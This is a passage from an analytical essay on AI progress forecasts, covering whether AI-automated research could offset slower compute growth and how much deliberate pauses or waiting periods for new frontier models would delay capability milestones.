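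These self-reports deserve some scepticism. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Some evidence doesn't rely on researchers' impressions. Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies that AI has more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

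### Whether automated research would offset a slowdown

If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, doubling the total pace without faster compute growth would require methods to improve about 45-fold a year. The table shows the pace if AI assistance achieves this and compute growth then slows, as a percentage of the central projection without such assistance, 0.18 nines a year.

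| Compute growth a year | Methods independent of compute | Half of their progress dependent | All of it dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| 2.5-fold | 174% | 144% | 114% |
| 1.5-fold | 156% | 103% | 50% |

In the table, the pace falls below the original projection only if spending goes flat and methods depend entirely on compute. But the table assumes that methods would keep improving 45-fold a year if compute kept growing at the same rate. Cotra's argument about easy ideas implies that sustaining even that improvement takes more and more help from AI, because staff and experiments are growing no faster than before.

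Cunningham and colleagues ask when the process would keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. They trace an efficiency gain through a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort improves algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if each gain leads to a larger one on the next pass. If the gains shrink instead, progress slows to a stop unless something else, such as more chips, sustains it.

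They calibrate the loop with Epoch AI's capability index, where a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Research effort and efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so they assume efficiency rises in proportion to effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, and they believe this figure is increasing.

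The staff surveys from 2026 give a similar number. Reported speed-ups at Anthropic rose from about 4-fold in spring to 12-fold in autumn, while its models gained perhaps 15 index points. The speed-up therefore grew by 7% to 8% per point, still about half of what is needed. However, the two indexes are not identical and the surveys are informal.

Below the threshold, AI amplifies growth that comes from chips and people but can't replace it. If compute and staff both grew half as fast, progress would eventually slow to half its amplified rate, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Automated research would raise the pace before and after a slowdown, but wouldn't make the slowdown much milder in relative terms. Above the threshold, this reasoning fails, and slower growth in compute might hardly matter for a time.

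How long a compute slowdown could continue to have little effect depends on whether labour can replace experiments. With plentiful AI labour, researchers might plan each experiment better and need fewer of them. But if testing whether an idea works at scale always takes a large run, extra labour soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, before AI did much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

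In the 2025 model with human researchers, halving compute growth from a fivefold trend would reduce horizon growth by about 45%. If AI made effective research labour grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, and nothing else in the model changed, the reduction would be about 30%. This version lets labour replace compute without limit, so 30% is probably too low.

AI might also help with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute used in training, and AI makes one of them need almost no compute. Efficiency doubles, then stops improving until the other process needs less compute too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect them where results are easy to check. They also warn that AI could improve ever faster at optimising algorithms without improving as much at broader work. This is a serious possibility for reliability, because METR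 measured the speed-up on well-defined tasks, and many failures in ordinary work come from unclear ones.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors consider none of the possible bottlenecks strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic likewise found no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months, but that period ends well before forecasters expect compute growth to slow, around 2028 to 2030.

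### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow down by choice. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, then delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

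*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast. In the group's model, the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In the central projection, two to three days of progress is about a thousandth of a nine, while six weeks of no progress at all would reduce the gain by 0.02 nines.

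| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training six weeks later, once | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
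| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

A waiting period slows progress more than a one-time delay of the same length because it applies to every generation of models, so each generation is late to help build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland's, so they don't independently confirm his.

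Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei regards a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

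A one-time pause delays every later milestone by the same amount, however many nines remain, whereas slower compute growth reduces progress every year. With 2.5-fold compute growth and methods that depend on compute, each year brings 43% less progress than before, about what would be lost in a complete five-month stop. With 1.5-fold growth, the yearly loss equals that of a nine-month stop. If AI research comes to sustain itself, however, a few months' delay just before that point could postpone far more progress than the same delay would today.

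Lifland also favours limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, such a limit restricts E, the compute for experiments. If E stopped growing while training compute still rose fivefold a year, progress in methods would gradually fade and the pace would fall to 59% of the central pace. If the limit also stopped training runs from growing, the pace would eventually fall to zero, unless AI could find better methods without more experiments.
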